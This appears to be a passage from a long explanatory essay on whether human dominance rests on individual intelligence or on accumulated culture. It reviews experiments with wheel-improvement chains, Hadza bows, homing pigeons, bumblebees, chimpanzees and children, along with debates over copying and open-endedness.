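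The experiment is good evidence that a design can improve without any growth in understanding, but weaker evidence that understanding hardly matters. Olivier Morin, who was not involved, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners don't tinker at random. The experimenters also noticed that students tended to put the centre of mass in a useful place, and thought these hunches certainly sped up the improvement. They couldn't measure by how much, because they ran no chains in which a computer moved the weights at random. They also didn't give any student all 25 tries, so the results don't show that five people in succession did better than one person would have with the same number of attempts.

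The task also made it easier to improve without understanding, because every student learned the exact speed of each wheel within about half a minute. Someone who changes how a village prepares a poisonous root may not see the harm for years. Such slow feedback would make it harder to improve without understanding, but it would make understanding harder too.

Osiurak, Reynaud and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding rose along with speed. The flat understanding scores in the original may therefore depend on details of the procedure. But students who handle better wheels may learn more from them, so a rise in both doesn't prove that understanding caused the improvement.

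Boyd answered Morin by citing an earlier computer experiment in which participants built virtual totem poles and had to make some tools before they could make others. People who could learn from others had an advantage over people who worked alone, and it grew as the task got harder. This shows that help from others matters more when a task is hard, but it doesn't show that understanding matters less.

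Even a rough understanding could help more the more parts a design has. A student who correctly ruled out half the positions on each spoke would have 6⁴, or 1,296, arrangements left, a sixteenth of the original number. If a device had ten adjustable parts, correctly ruling out half the settings for each would leave about a thousandth of the possibilities. But a mistaken theory would rule out the best designs just as efficiently, and most of the theories the students inherited were incomplete or irrelevant.

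### Hadza bow makers

The students had never seen such a wheel before. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood instead asked how much people understand about a tool they have made and used all their lives. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows, and over 95 per cent of Hadza men own one. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the string sat further from the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with engineers' findings.

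The Hadza bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know measurably more than younger ones, and no small group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Lack of practice or motivation probably doesn't explain the gaps, since boys start making bows as young as three and the bows provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet.

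But these men were making a bow that already worked. Whoever improved it in the past might have understood it better than they do, and later makers could then simply copy the result. A bow maker may also be able to sense what is wrong with the bow he is holding without being able to answer questions about bows in general. Harris does not think the findings refute the cognitive niche. He told ASU News that the two theories are compatible, and that causal knowledge was more likely to accompany some features of Hadza bows and arrows than others.

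The wheel and the bows are good evidence that people can keep or improve a tool without fully understanding it. Homing pigeons presumably improve their routes without any theory of routes, so some improvements can accumulate with very little understanding. But no animal has developed anything like a bow that way, and nobody has shown that people could have done so without at least partial understanding.

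### Necessary, sufficient or a result

Suppose everyone agreed that humans are much better than chimpanzees at reasoning about causes they can't see. This ability might be necessary for cumulative culture, or it might be sufficient, so that any species that acquired it would begin to accumulate knowledge. Or it might be a result of cumulative culture, either because natural selection favoured good reasoners once there were complicated tools to use, or because children who grow up with tools and explanations learn to reason better. In each case, humans would have both the ability and the culture, and chimpanzees would have much less of either, as we see now.

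Several accounts treat abilities that supposedly caused culture as results of it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced forms of teaching, cooperation and understanding of other minds evolved because foragers increasingly depended on passing on what they knew. Gardenfors and Lombard (2020), in *Technology led to more abstract causal reasoning*, make a similar case for reasoning about forces, using throwing spears, bows and poisoned arrows. A thrower feels the force in his own arm, but a bent bow stores it, and poison works out of sight after the arrow has struck. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* proposes that small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention were enough to let creatures with minds much like a chimpanzee's rely more on social learning. People then built surroundings in which children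 could learn still more. Reading must have developed in roughly this way, since writing is too recent for people to have evolved to read.

It is also hard to tell what tests of apes and children measure. Laland and Seed warn that finding a difference in performance is much easier than identifying the mental ability responsible for it. Apes and monkeys reliably choose a tool of the right length, but often fail when the right choice depends on gravity or support. Some researchers conclude that these animals don't understand hidden causes, while others think the tests demand too much attention or memory. Children who have to make a simple tool by themselves, such as a hook from a piece of wire, don't seem to do better than other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine, by which time they have had years of teaching.

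Abilities need not appear in children in the order in which they evolved, so toddlers' early lead over apes in learning from others does not show that social learning evolved first.

Laland and Seed conclude that no single ability unique to humans explains human cognition. They think humans are good at many things that reinforce one another. This view is close to both Pinker's account and the cultural brain hypothesis. If causes reinforce one another over a million years or more, it may be possible to find out which came first, but that wouldn't show which had the larger effect.

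### Dividing the credit

A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose that what a population can achieve is its members' individual intelligence multiplied by the knowledge they share. The numbers here are invented:

| | Little shared knowledge (1) | Much shared knowledge (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-like minds (1) | 1 | 10 |
| Human minds (3) | 3 | 30 |

The gain from the top left to the bottom right is 29. If intelligence rises first, it adds 2 and knowledge then adds 27, so intelligence accounts for about 7 per cent of the gain. If knowledge rises first, it adds 9 and intelligence then adds 20, so intelligence accounts for about 69 per cent. Of the 29 points, 18 appear only when both have risen, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain is due to intelligence.

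A logarithmic scale gives a fixed answer. Intelligence rose threefold and knowledge tenfold, so intelligence gets 32 per cent of the credit whichever rises first. But this treats the two as independent. If better minds allowed knowledge to grow from 1 to 10, all the credit could go to intelligence, but it could equally go to knowledge if growing knowledge made natural selection favour better minds. The combination in the top right cell may not be possible, since chimpanzees that grew up in human homes were surrounded by human knowledge and took in very little of it.

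Narrower questions do have answers, such as why Franklin's men and the Inuit fared differently. Both groups belong in the bottom row because both had human minds, so the difference has to come from something else, such as what they knew. Boyd and Henrich argue mostly from comparisons of this kind, while Pinker is mainly explaining the difference between the rows. They can both be right, because a factor that doesn't vary within a comparison can't explain the differences in it, however important it is. Step 2 is the claim that shared knowledge, and not individual intelligence, is the cause of human dominance. It is therefore reasonable about differences between human societies, but the evidence doesn't justify ruling out individual intelligence as a cause of human dominance over other animals.

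In this model, extra intelligence also adds more for those who already know a lot. One more point of intelligence adds 1 in the left column and 10 in the right. Real abilities may not multiply so neatly. Knowledge sometimes replaces reasoning, as when a cook who knows no chemistry follows a recipe, and then extra intelligence adds less.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Evidence that reasoning improved well before tools began to accumulate would support Pinker's view, and evidence of the reverse order would support the cultural view. But archaeologists often infer how well people reasoned from the tools they left. Derex and his colleagues warn against this, because a good bow does not prove exceptional reasoning if people can arrive at it through small changes they poorly understand. Settling the order would take some other sign of ability, perhaps from fossil skulls or ancient DNA,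 and neither measures reasoning directly.

Experiments are more practical. Researchers could choose people for their skill at technical reasoning, show them the same earlier designs as everyone else, and see whether their chains improve a device faster. They could also run chains in which a computer makes random changes and keeps the best. Osiurak and Reynaud would have a stronger case if these fell far behind the human chains, and Boyd and Derex would if they kept up. It would help to include people without Western schooling, since the French students may have got their hunches about wheels from school or bicycles.

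Derex (2026) treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture requires causal reasoning or is only sped up by it. Biologists often assume that group life favours intelligence in animals because companions are hard to predict. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) argue that companions can also reduce uncertainty, and so reduce the need for intelligence. Pinker's theory requires that access to other people's knowledge made individual reasoning more valuable to human ancestors. If that access partly replaced reasoning instead, selection for cleverer individuals would have weakened as shared knowledge grew.

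## What other animals learn from one another and build on

According to step 3 of the argument, no other species has accumulated knowledge as humans have. The usual objection is that animals have culture too. This combines the claim that animals pass on what they have learned with the claim that later animals improve on it. Only the claim about improvement conflicts with step 3, because a species could keep a tradition going for ten thousand years without adding to what its inventor knew.

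### Traditions that animals pass on

Showing that a group of animals has a tradition usually takes an experiment. The bluehead wrasse, a coral reef fish, keeps mating at the same sites. Dalmaijer recounts in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) that when a biologist replaced whole populations, the new fish adopted different sites. Custom, and not just the quality of the sites, must therefore have influenced where the earlier fish mated.

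Wildlife managers have done something similar on land by moving bighorn sheep and moose to unfamiliar country. Jesmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that most of these animals didn't migrate at first, but that over the decades herds migrated more and followed the spring growth of plants better. This is closer to accumulation than the wrasse's custom, because later generations seem to have known the land better than earlier ones. Researchers can't easily tell from herd records how much each animal learned from its elders and how much it found out alone. Animals can also inherit a route without meeting any animal that knew it. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* describes how travelling animals wear paths through vegetation, which later animals follow because it takes less energy than making new ones.

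Bumblebees have traditions too, at least in the laboratory. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) trained a bee to open a puzzle box in one of two ways, then put the bee in a colony. The other bees learned the same method and still preferred it after discovering the alternative. In two colonies without a trained bee, 13 bees worked out how to open the box on their own, but they were less proficient.

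None of this seems to require a special faculty for culture. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues write in *Beyond social learning* that bumblebees learn to associate other bees with food much as Pavlov's dog learned to associate a metronome with food. When experimenters paired other bees with something bitter, the learners avoided whatever those bees were associated with. So transmission is common, and it may be older and simpler than human teaching suggests.

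### Pigeons that find shorter routes home

A homing pigeon that makes the same journey repeatedly settles on its own route, which is usually longer than necessary. In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, Sasaki and Biro (2017) tested whether a succession of birds would find shorter routes. They took ten pigeons to a farm 8.6 km from their loft and released each one alone 12 times. They then paired each pigeon with one that had never flown from there and released the pair 12 times. Next they replaced the original bird with another newcomer and released the new pair 12 times. They continued in this way for five "generations". For comparison, they released ten single birds and ten unchanging pairs 60 times each.

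By the end of the fifth generation, the chains' routes were 1.2 km shorter than at the end of the first. Over the same number of flights, the single birds shortened theirs by only 0.05 km, and the unchanging pairs lengthened theirs by 0.04 km. No bird in a chain made the journey more than 24 times, so individual practice doesn't explain the chains' greater improvement. A new partner usually made the route worse at first, but the pair recovered and typically went on to beat the previous generation's best. Routes from the same chain, even three generations apart, were also more alike than routes from different chains, so later birds must have learned something from earlier ones.

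The samples were small. Some birds never came home and some pairs kept separating in flight, which left eight chains, nine single birds and six unchanging pairs. The chains improved faster than either comparison group, but the differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.038 and 0.047).

Sasaki and Biro suggested that newcomers contribute new variations, and that pigeons can tell whether a variation helps and drop those that don't. Dalmaijer's simulation produced a similar improvement without any such judgement. At each moment, an artificial bird's next heading was a weighted average of four directions:

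heading = w₁ × (towards home) + w₂ × (with the partner) + w₃ × (towards the next remembered landmark) + w₄ × (straight ahead)

The weights add up to one. Each direction includes random error, so the agents' sense of home is only approximate. Dalmaijer replaced the agents one at a time, as Sasaki and Biro had done with the pigeons, and measured efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. With the weights that most favoured improvement, efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation in the chains and hardly at all in single agents or unchanging pairs. The improvement almost vanished when he removed the sense of home, the attraction to a partner or the memory for landmarks.

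An experienced agent may remember a route that bends too far west. Its new partner remembers no route, so it relies more on its rough sense of where home is and tends to fly slightly further east. Because the two stay close together, the newcomer pulls the pair a little towards the straight line and memorises this slightly better route. When the older agent leaves, the newcomer becomes the experienced one and the process repeats. Dalmaijer points to a similar effect in great tits, whose foraging became more efficient when naive birds joined the group and adopted the better techniques.

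Inheriting a route doesn't seem to have helped these agents much. With the weights that gave the straightest final routes, chains of agents that remembered nothing did at least as well (an efficiency of 0.894) as chains of agents that inherited a route (0.884). Replacing agents may have helped mainly by removing bad habits, which is not how people improved the axe. Dalmaijer avoids the term "cumulative culture" and calls the result "cumulative route improvements".

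A simulation can show what would be enough to produce an improvement, but not what pigeons do, so Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, returned to the recorded flights. They combined the routes that single pigeons had settled on into artificial chains, using seven rules. The simplest rule averaged the two birds' routes. Others gave more weight to the experienced bird or to the bird with the better route, and one completely ignored the bird with the worse route.

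Routes got shorter under all seven rules. The real pigeons improved about as much as averaging predicts, and less than three of the rules that involve judging routes predict. Experienced and naive pigeons also had about equal influence, as measured by which bird flew in front, and averaging was the only rule consistent with that.

Averaging works here because pigeons make errors in both directions. If one bird strays east and another strays west, a route between the two is straighter, even if neither bird notices. But averaging preserves knowledge poorly. The newest bird contributes half of the final route, the one before it a quarter and the one before that an eighth, so the earliest birds soon have little influence. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a chain of five pigeons did only about as well as a flock of 2.12 birds with equal influence.

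The case for averaging isn't conclusive. The model assumes that birds follow each rule perfectly. Pigeons that tried to follow the better navigator but often misjudged which bird that was would have done worse than the model predicts. The birds also may not have been trying to minimise distance, since a familiar landmark can be worth a detour.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that shorter routes alone are not enough to show cultural transmission, partly because the pigeons showed no sign of evaluating their performance. But Mesoudi and Thornton's four core criteria don't require an animal to recognise an improvement. On that reading the pigeons still meet the criteria, though the criteria now seem easier to meet than they did in 2018.

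Passing on a route in this way doesn't bring pigeons much closer to human culture. Averaging improves a route because all pigeons have a rough idea of the same best answer, whereas averaging a harpoon and a fish spear wouldn't produce a better weapon. Bridges and colleagues also note that a single bird could in theory have arrived at the final route, so the pigeons never left their zone of latent solutions, the set of things a member of the species could invent alone.

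### Skills that experimenters had to supply

Bridges and colleagues designed their 2024 bumblebee experiment to test whether an animal could learn from another something it couldn't invent itself. To open a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned a lid and uncovered sugar solution. Pushing the blue tab alone earned no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and one for 24. One bee pushed one blue tab fully aside, and no bee opened a box.

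Even training a demonstrator was difficult. Bees readily learned to push the red tab, but when it was blocked they ignored the blue one and kept shoving at the red until they gave up. The experimenters had to put a reward under the blue tab and then gradually take it away. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for 30 to 40 foraging sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never been rewarded for pushing the blue tab.

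The five bees that learned to open the box all had a demonstrator that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. Another five bees had demonstrators that pushed the tabs separately, and none of them learned. Squeezing shortens the time between the unrewarded push and the food, and a bee that follows closely behind ends up making the same movement. The successful bees may therefore have learned by following, without imitating in the human sense. Only two of these five opened ten or more boxes when they later foraged alone.

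van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, did a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a kind of vending machine in each group's enclosure. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay nearby. The chimpanzees were clearly interested, since both groups managed to break off the lid in the first week and eat the stored peanuts. But in three months none of them worked the drawer successfully.

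The experimenters then took one adult female from each group and taught her to use the machine in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Within two months of the two females' return, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to start handling the machine sooner and, once they had started, to solve it sooner. A statistical analysis of who had watched whom supported social learning, but the share of learning events due to it could have been anywhere from 18.5 to 100 per cent.

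The two phases are not perfectly comparable. In the first phase the machine stood in the enclosure and worked automatically. In the second it was attached to the mesh by the indoor quarters, and an experimenter supplied the peanuts. Thieves also took most of the video from the first phase, so the evidence for the hundreds of failed attempts is largely the researchers' own observation. But these problems don't easily explain why chimpanzees that had watched more successes learned sooner.

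Experiments like these can't rule out individual invention. Suppose each chimpanzee had a one per cent chance of solving the machine within three months, independently of the others. The chance that all 66 would fail is 0.99⁶⁶, or about 52 per cent. The machines stayed in place for another eight months, and keepers never found a ball inside one. If the chance of success stayed the same throughout, the chance that all 66 would fail for the full eleven months is about 9 per cent. Invention therefore looks rare, but a skill that one chimpanzee in a hundred can discover in a few months would turn up repeatedly in the wild. Bridges and colleagues accept that perhaps one bee in a million could open their box unaided, though a bumblebee typically forages for only about eight days.

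It isn't obvious whether a skill that only one chimpanzee in 100 could invent would lie inside the zone of latent solutions. A member of the species could invent it, but the other 99 would still depend on that one. Human inventions are also the work of particular people. Someone was able to take each step towards the smartphone, though no one could have taken them all.

This also explains why both experiments needed human trainers. If a bee had opened the box or a chimpanzee had worked the machine unaided, the skill would have been inside the zone. Experimenters have to supply the skill themselves to show that an animal can learn a single skill from beyond the zone. The results are evidence that bees and chimpanzees can learn such a skill, but not that they could invent one.

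Neither experiment showed a useful innovation spreading among the animals and then a second innovation building on it. Three bees that had started as observers later served as demonstrators, but only after the experimenters had trained them further. The chimpanzees learned from one another without further human help, but they passed on the same solution.

### Tool sets, potatoes and songs

To see many steps, researchers have to look at longer histories in the wild. Some chimpanzees in the Congo region use two tools to catch termites. They use a strong stick to dig a tunnel to an underground nest, then pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip and thread it down the tunnel. When termites bite the stem, the chimpanzee pulls it out and eats them. Wooden tools rot and leave little record, so it is hard to check the natural guess that the fishing stem came first and the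 digging stick later.

Mainly female chimpanzees move to a new group when they mature, taking their genes and habits with them. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues therefore compared genetic links between 35 study sites with the foraging behaviours seen at each, which they sorted by whether they needed no tool, a simple tool or a set of tools. As the University of Zurich explains in *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* (2024), tool sets had the strongest links across populations that are now far apart, as one would expect if chimpanzees seldom invent tool sets and mostly acquire them from other groups. Where one site had a tool set and another had only a simpler version, genetic evidence also pointed to past migration between them.

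*Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024) claims only "a few instances of cumulative culture". Its evidence that apes have built one technique on another without human help is the best so far, but it is indirect. Nobody saw a female bring a digging stick to a new group, or saw chimpanzees add one to an existing practice. Populations that share ancestors may also share inherited tendencies that make some inventions easier. A migrant could also have shown her new companions that there were termites underground, and they could then have worked out for themselves how to reach the insects.

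The history of potato washing among Japanese macaques is shorter but better documented. In 1953 a young female called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and wiping off the sand. Within ten years macaques were washing potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly because they liked the salt. By the 1980s some were stealing washed potatoes, and others had dug pools where thieves wouldn't see them. They would have had no reason to dig the pools without the earlier washing habit. But no step was very hard, and nobody has shown that a macaque needed to learn the earlier steps from others before it could manage the later ones.

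New Caledonian crows tear tools from pandanus leaves and use them to fish for grubs. The tools come in wide, narrow and stepped designs, which seem to have diverged from a single origin. As with the termite tools, researchers inferred this history rather than observing it.

Humpback whales change their songs quickly enough for researchers to follow the changes as they happen. The anthropologist Thomas Morgan says in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* that the songs evolve, spread between groups and become more complex over time. But Allen and colleagues reported in 2018 that when a population abandons its song for a new one, the new song is simpler.

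It is also unclear whether a more complex song is better at anything. If it attracted more mates, it would meet the criterion of improvement. Otherwise, the changes would be more like fashions in first names. An experiment might settle this, but Bridges and colleagues remark that it is hard to see how anyone would run one on wild humpback whales.

The table shows how well each case meets the core criteria: (i) a change in behaviour, (ii) its spread by social learning, (iii) an improvement in performance and (iv) repetition of the whole process.

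| Case | Core criteria | Could one animal have invented it? | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon routes | All four, if improvement by averaging counts | Yes, in principle | The pigeons |
| Bumblebees and the two-step box | (ii) and (iii) for one skill, but no repeated improvement | Probably not, though three colonies are a small test | Human training |
| Chimpanzees and the ball machine | (ii) and (iii) for one skill, but no repeated improvement | Apparently very rarely, if at all | Human training |
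| Chimpanzee tool sets | Possibly all four, but inferred rather than observed | Disputed | The chimpanzees |
| Macaque potato washing | (i), probably (ii), and perhaps the rest | Probably, at each step | The macaques |
| Humpback song | (i), (ii) and repeated change, but no known improvement | Not tested | The whales |

No case combines observed, repeated improvement with a result that one animal could not have reached. The pigeons showed repeated improvement, and the trained bees and chimpanzees learned skills that seem beyond what one animal could invent. The tool sets may involve both, so they matter most to step 3.

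### How Tennie and Whiten read the evidence

The dispute over these results is partly about what animals copy. Claudio Tennie, one of the researchers who proposed the zone of latent solutions, distinguishes copying know-how, meaning the technique itself, from learning where to go or what to pick up. He and others think only humans regularly copy know-how.

Captive apes provide some of the best evidence that wild apes work out behaviours for themselves rather than copying them. Chimpanzees that had never seen nut cracking or algae scooping have invented both, and gorillas have invented a way of handling nettles that researchers had thought they must copy. Great apes have also failed to copy arbitrary gestures made by humans. If apes can arrive at a behaviour without seeing it done, it is simpler to suppose that wild apes do the same.

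The psychologist Andrew Whiten, who also worked on the tool-set study, thinks that animals do copy know-how, partly because of experiments with a box that can be opened in two ways. If each animal worked out the technique alone, both methods should be about equally common regardless of which one it had seen. Instead, animals tend to use the method they saw. Whiten's opponents reply that apes without a demonstrator usually discover both methods. An ape that saw a companion poke a stick into a box might pay more attention to the hole, and then discover poking for itself.

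Observations in the wild have not settled the matter. Chimpanzee communities differ in how they fish for termites, even in how they combine the small steps, which is hard to explain if each chimpanzee works out the technique alone. In one group, chimpanzees began putting grass in their ears after a companion did it. The habit has no obvious use that would lead several chimpanzees to it independently, but nobody controlled what they had seen or done beforehand.

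Field experiments are also hard to interpret. Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees nuts, stones and already-cracked nuts for more than a year, and none learned to crack nuts. The researchers concluded that nut cracking requires copying. Critics answered that the chimpanzees may not have wanted to eat the nuts, in which case their failure would be weak evidence that they lacked the ability. The experiment also didn't show that these chimpanzees would have learned from a skilled companion.

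van Leeuwen and colleagues dealt with both problems, since their chimpanzees plainly wanted peanuts and some did learn once they had a model. They conclude that chimpanzees can copy know-how, but also say that further work must establish whether the learners copied the technique or picked up simpler information, such as which objects to use. A chimpanzee that had learned from its companions that the ball belonged in the drawer might have worked out the rest alone. A follow-up could teach different models different ways of working the machine and see whether their observers differed too, provided that untrained chimpanzees didn't discover either way.

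The two sides disagree partly because they start from different defaults. Tennie's side asks for proof that an ape could not have invented a behaviour, which no experiment can fully provide. In *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, five chimpanzees tested alone invented part of an apparently difficult sequence, and some chimpanzees in a group without a demonstrator eventually worked out all of it. This is a good reason for long control periods, but if researchers explain every failure by saying that the animals needed more time, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

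If chimpanzees couldn't copy know-how, that would explain why they have accumulated so little. Whiten's side holds that they can, so it has to explain what else holds them back. Even if Whiten is right about copying, most of the difference between chimpanzee and human tools remains unexplained. Derex also notes in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* that the proposed animal cases of cumulative culture typically lack sustained increases in complexity.

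The tool-set study suggests one reason chimpanzees build less on one another's inventions than humans do. Their groups exchange few members, so a useful invention is unlikely to be combined with another that would improve it. The study proposes that human ancestors began to move between groups more often and eventually came to depend on the exchange. That would extend the collective-brain account to apes, and the number of connections between groups would explain much of the difference.

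But contact can't be the whole explanation. In the Zambian experiment, a chimpanzee called Rachel watched nine successes, learned the skill and went on to use it 926 times, while Renate, in the same group, watched 406 and never managed it. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which children who had failed to solve a problem alone were more likely than chimpanzees to solve it after a demonstration. They suggest that humans are more motivated to watch others and more willing to give up an old habit for a better one. If that is right, chimpanzees could meet their neighbours as often as people do and still learn much less from them.

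## What remains distinctive about human culture

If pigeons can improve a route over several generations, and chimpanzees may have added one termite tool to another, we can no longer assume that only human culture accumulates. Yet Laland and Seed count only about 20 types of tool among chimpanzees, fewer than many household kitchens contain. Something other than accumulation itself must explain the difference.

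Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that neither accumulation nor faithful transmission is likely to explain why human culture is so powerful, because both also occur outside it. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with two kinds of biological inheritance that don't change the DNA sequence. In epigenetic inheritance, offspring receive chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Parental effects are the other ways in which a parent's body or behaviour influences its young, such as how well a mother stocks her eggs with nutrients.

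A species can evidently copy very faithfully without building on what it copies. The anthropologist Eli Elster writes in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* that groups of swamp sparrows appear to have kept the same song syllables for centuries. Leafcutter ants, one of Morgan's examples in Arizona State University's account, are a weaker example. A young queen starts her new colony's crop with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and ants have done this for so many millions of years that the crop now differs genetically from wild fungus. But the queen passes on the fungus itself and not a method of growing it, so this is hardly learning.

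Morgan and Feldman then examine seven other features that might set human culture apart. People pass on what they acquire during their lives, they inherit from many people besides their parents, and they often invent with a purpose, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of need. The Zambian chimpanzees also passed on an acquired skill, and not only from parent to child, so at least the first two features aren't unique to humans. Three more candidates are culture's effects on the fitness of organisms, the fitness of their genes and the way evolution proceeds. Morgan and Feldman conclude that the seventh feature is the distinctive one. It is the scope of what culture can transmit, which they consider open-ended in humans.

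Elster distinguishes two things that researchers mean when they call human culture distinctive. One is its breadth. Animal traditions mostly concern food and mating, while human ones extend to shoelaces, table manners and space stations. The other is the ability to get past a limit by bringing in something new. Chimpanzees that learned from one another might find the best possible rock for smashing nuts, but they could not improve further using only a fist and a rock. Tying the rock to a stick adds leverage, which makes a better nutcracker and also helps with cutting and throwing.

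In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) makes much the same distinction between improving a tool that uses known effects and learning to use a new effect. He attributes the open-endedness of human culture to the use of new effects.

Morgan suggests that this ability has a cognitive basis. Animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions, or to treat part of a task as a goal in its own right. To make his sons' breakfast, for example, he has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them to the right consistency and serve the result, and each of these subgoals has its own sequence of steps.

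Subgoals let a limited memory handle a long task. Without them, someone who can keep only ten things in mind is limited to a plan of ten actions. If each of the ten items is a subgoal with ten steps, and each step consists of ten actions, the plan has a thousand actions. The person never has to think about more than ten items at once, apart from remembering the current place at each level. Subgoals also make a technique easier to extend, because someone can insert a new one, such as fitting a handle, without changing the rest.

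### Copying, teaching and a three-stage box

Tomasello et al. (1993), in *Cultural learning*, emphasized transmission, specifically a child's capacity to acquire culture from others. An experiment by Nagell and colleagues, *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1993), supported this view. They gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake-like tool and put something desirable out of reach. A human demonstrator used the rake in one of two ways, one less efficient than the other.

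The children copied whichever method they had seen, even the inefficient one. The chimpanzees behaved the same way after either demonstration, but they did better than chimpanzees that had seen none. Apparently, the demonstrations taught them that the rake could bring the object closer, and they worked out for themselves how to use it. Call and Tomasello found in *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)* that 16 orangutans also ignored the demonstrator's method.

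The chimpanzees' approach makes sense for anyone who just wants the food, but the children's helps when a step has a purpose they can't see. As in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, though, a human demonstrator may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, used a puzzle box to test whether groups could build one solution on another. Pushing a door aside released carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and released apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released grapes. Children instead got stickers, which became larger and more attractive at each stage.

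| Group | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| One group of capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, the experimenters trained one female to work all three stages, but her companions did little better. The chimpanzees did seem to want the better food. Some poked stalks through the holes that let out the smell, and in all 29 attempts they went for the best food available. Dean and colleagues found no sign that theft, domination by high-ranking animals or neglect of low-ranking ones held the apes and monkeys back.

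The children treated the box as a shared task. They gave one another spoken instructions 23 times and gave away 215 stickers, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. Children who received more instruction and more gifts tended to get further, as did those who copied more. All 15 who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied what they saw. The same was true of only one of the eight who didn't complete the first stage.

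Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. They concede that a clever child might copy more, but argue that this wouldn't explain why other children taught that child or gave them stickers. However, one child's success could explain all three behaviours in the group, because once a child has solved the box, the others have more to copy and that child has advice and stickers to give.

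*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) adds to this doubt by reporting a later experiment in which children could reach the final stage without social support. The box therefore meets a definition of cumulative culture based on each stage building on the one before, but not a definition that requires a result no individual could reach alone. The original experiment is good evidence that young children share solutions far more readily than chimpanzees and capuchins do, but weaker evidence that they needed to share them to reach the final stage. The primatologist Victoria Horner pointed out in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that the original experiment also does not show that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture at all.

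Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, argue that human technology doesn't depend on copying bodily movements. They learned to type without copying anyone's finger movements, and computer manufacturers work from written manuals. Dances and gestures require such copying, but they don't usually improve the way tools do. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work, likewise finds that people can accumulate improvements just by copying successful solutions, though teaching and language make this more likely.

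So exact imitation is probably not what makes human culture special. But transmission includes much more than imitation.

### What language and writing add

An animal that learns by watching can learn only about what is in front of it. Words let people pass on knowledge of absent things, such as where the seals will be in spring or what to do if the ice cracks. They also let people compare plans before trying them. Laland and Seed point out that speakers can share forecasts as well as memories, and cite simulations in which sharing knowledge makes searching many possibilities far more efficient.

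Instruction can also supply what a demonstration leaves out. One sentence in a shared language might have persuaded Burke and Wills's party to roast their nardoo. According to Thornton and Mesoudi, experiments show that spoken teaching gives no advantage with simple tools but starts to help as tools become harder to understand by looking at them. They suggest that increasingly complicated tools favoured better teaching, which then allowed more complicated tools. If so, language was partly a result of accumulated culture as well as a cause of it.

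Speech preserves knowledge only while somebody remembers it. A written method can outlast everyone who knew it, as did the furnace design that Thwaites copied. Readers can rarely recover all of a method, because writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. Animals also leave information in their surroundings, but a herd's path shows only a route, while writing can record almost anything that people can put into words.

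The oldest known writing is a little over 5,000 years old, which is too recent to explain how foragers spread across the planet. Language is certainly older, but speech leaves no fossils, and nobody knows how its origins relate to those of the first complicated tools.

### Is open-endedness an explanation?

It would be circular to say that people keep inventing new kinds of things because their culture is open-ended, since "open-ended" describes what human culture has done. *The transition from animal to human culture* treats animal traditions as a dead end and frames the problem as how human ancestors got out of it. Morgan's hypothesis about subgoals could help solve that problem, because researchers can test animals for the relevant ability without looking at what their cultures have produced.

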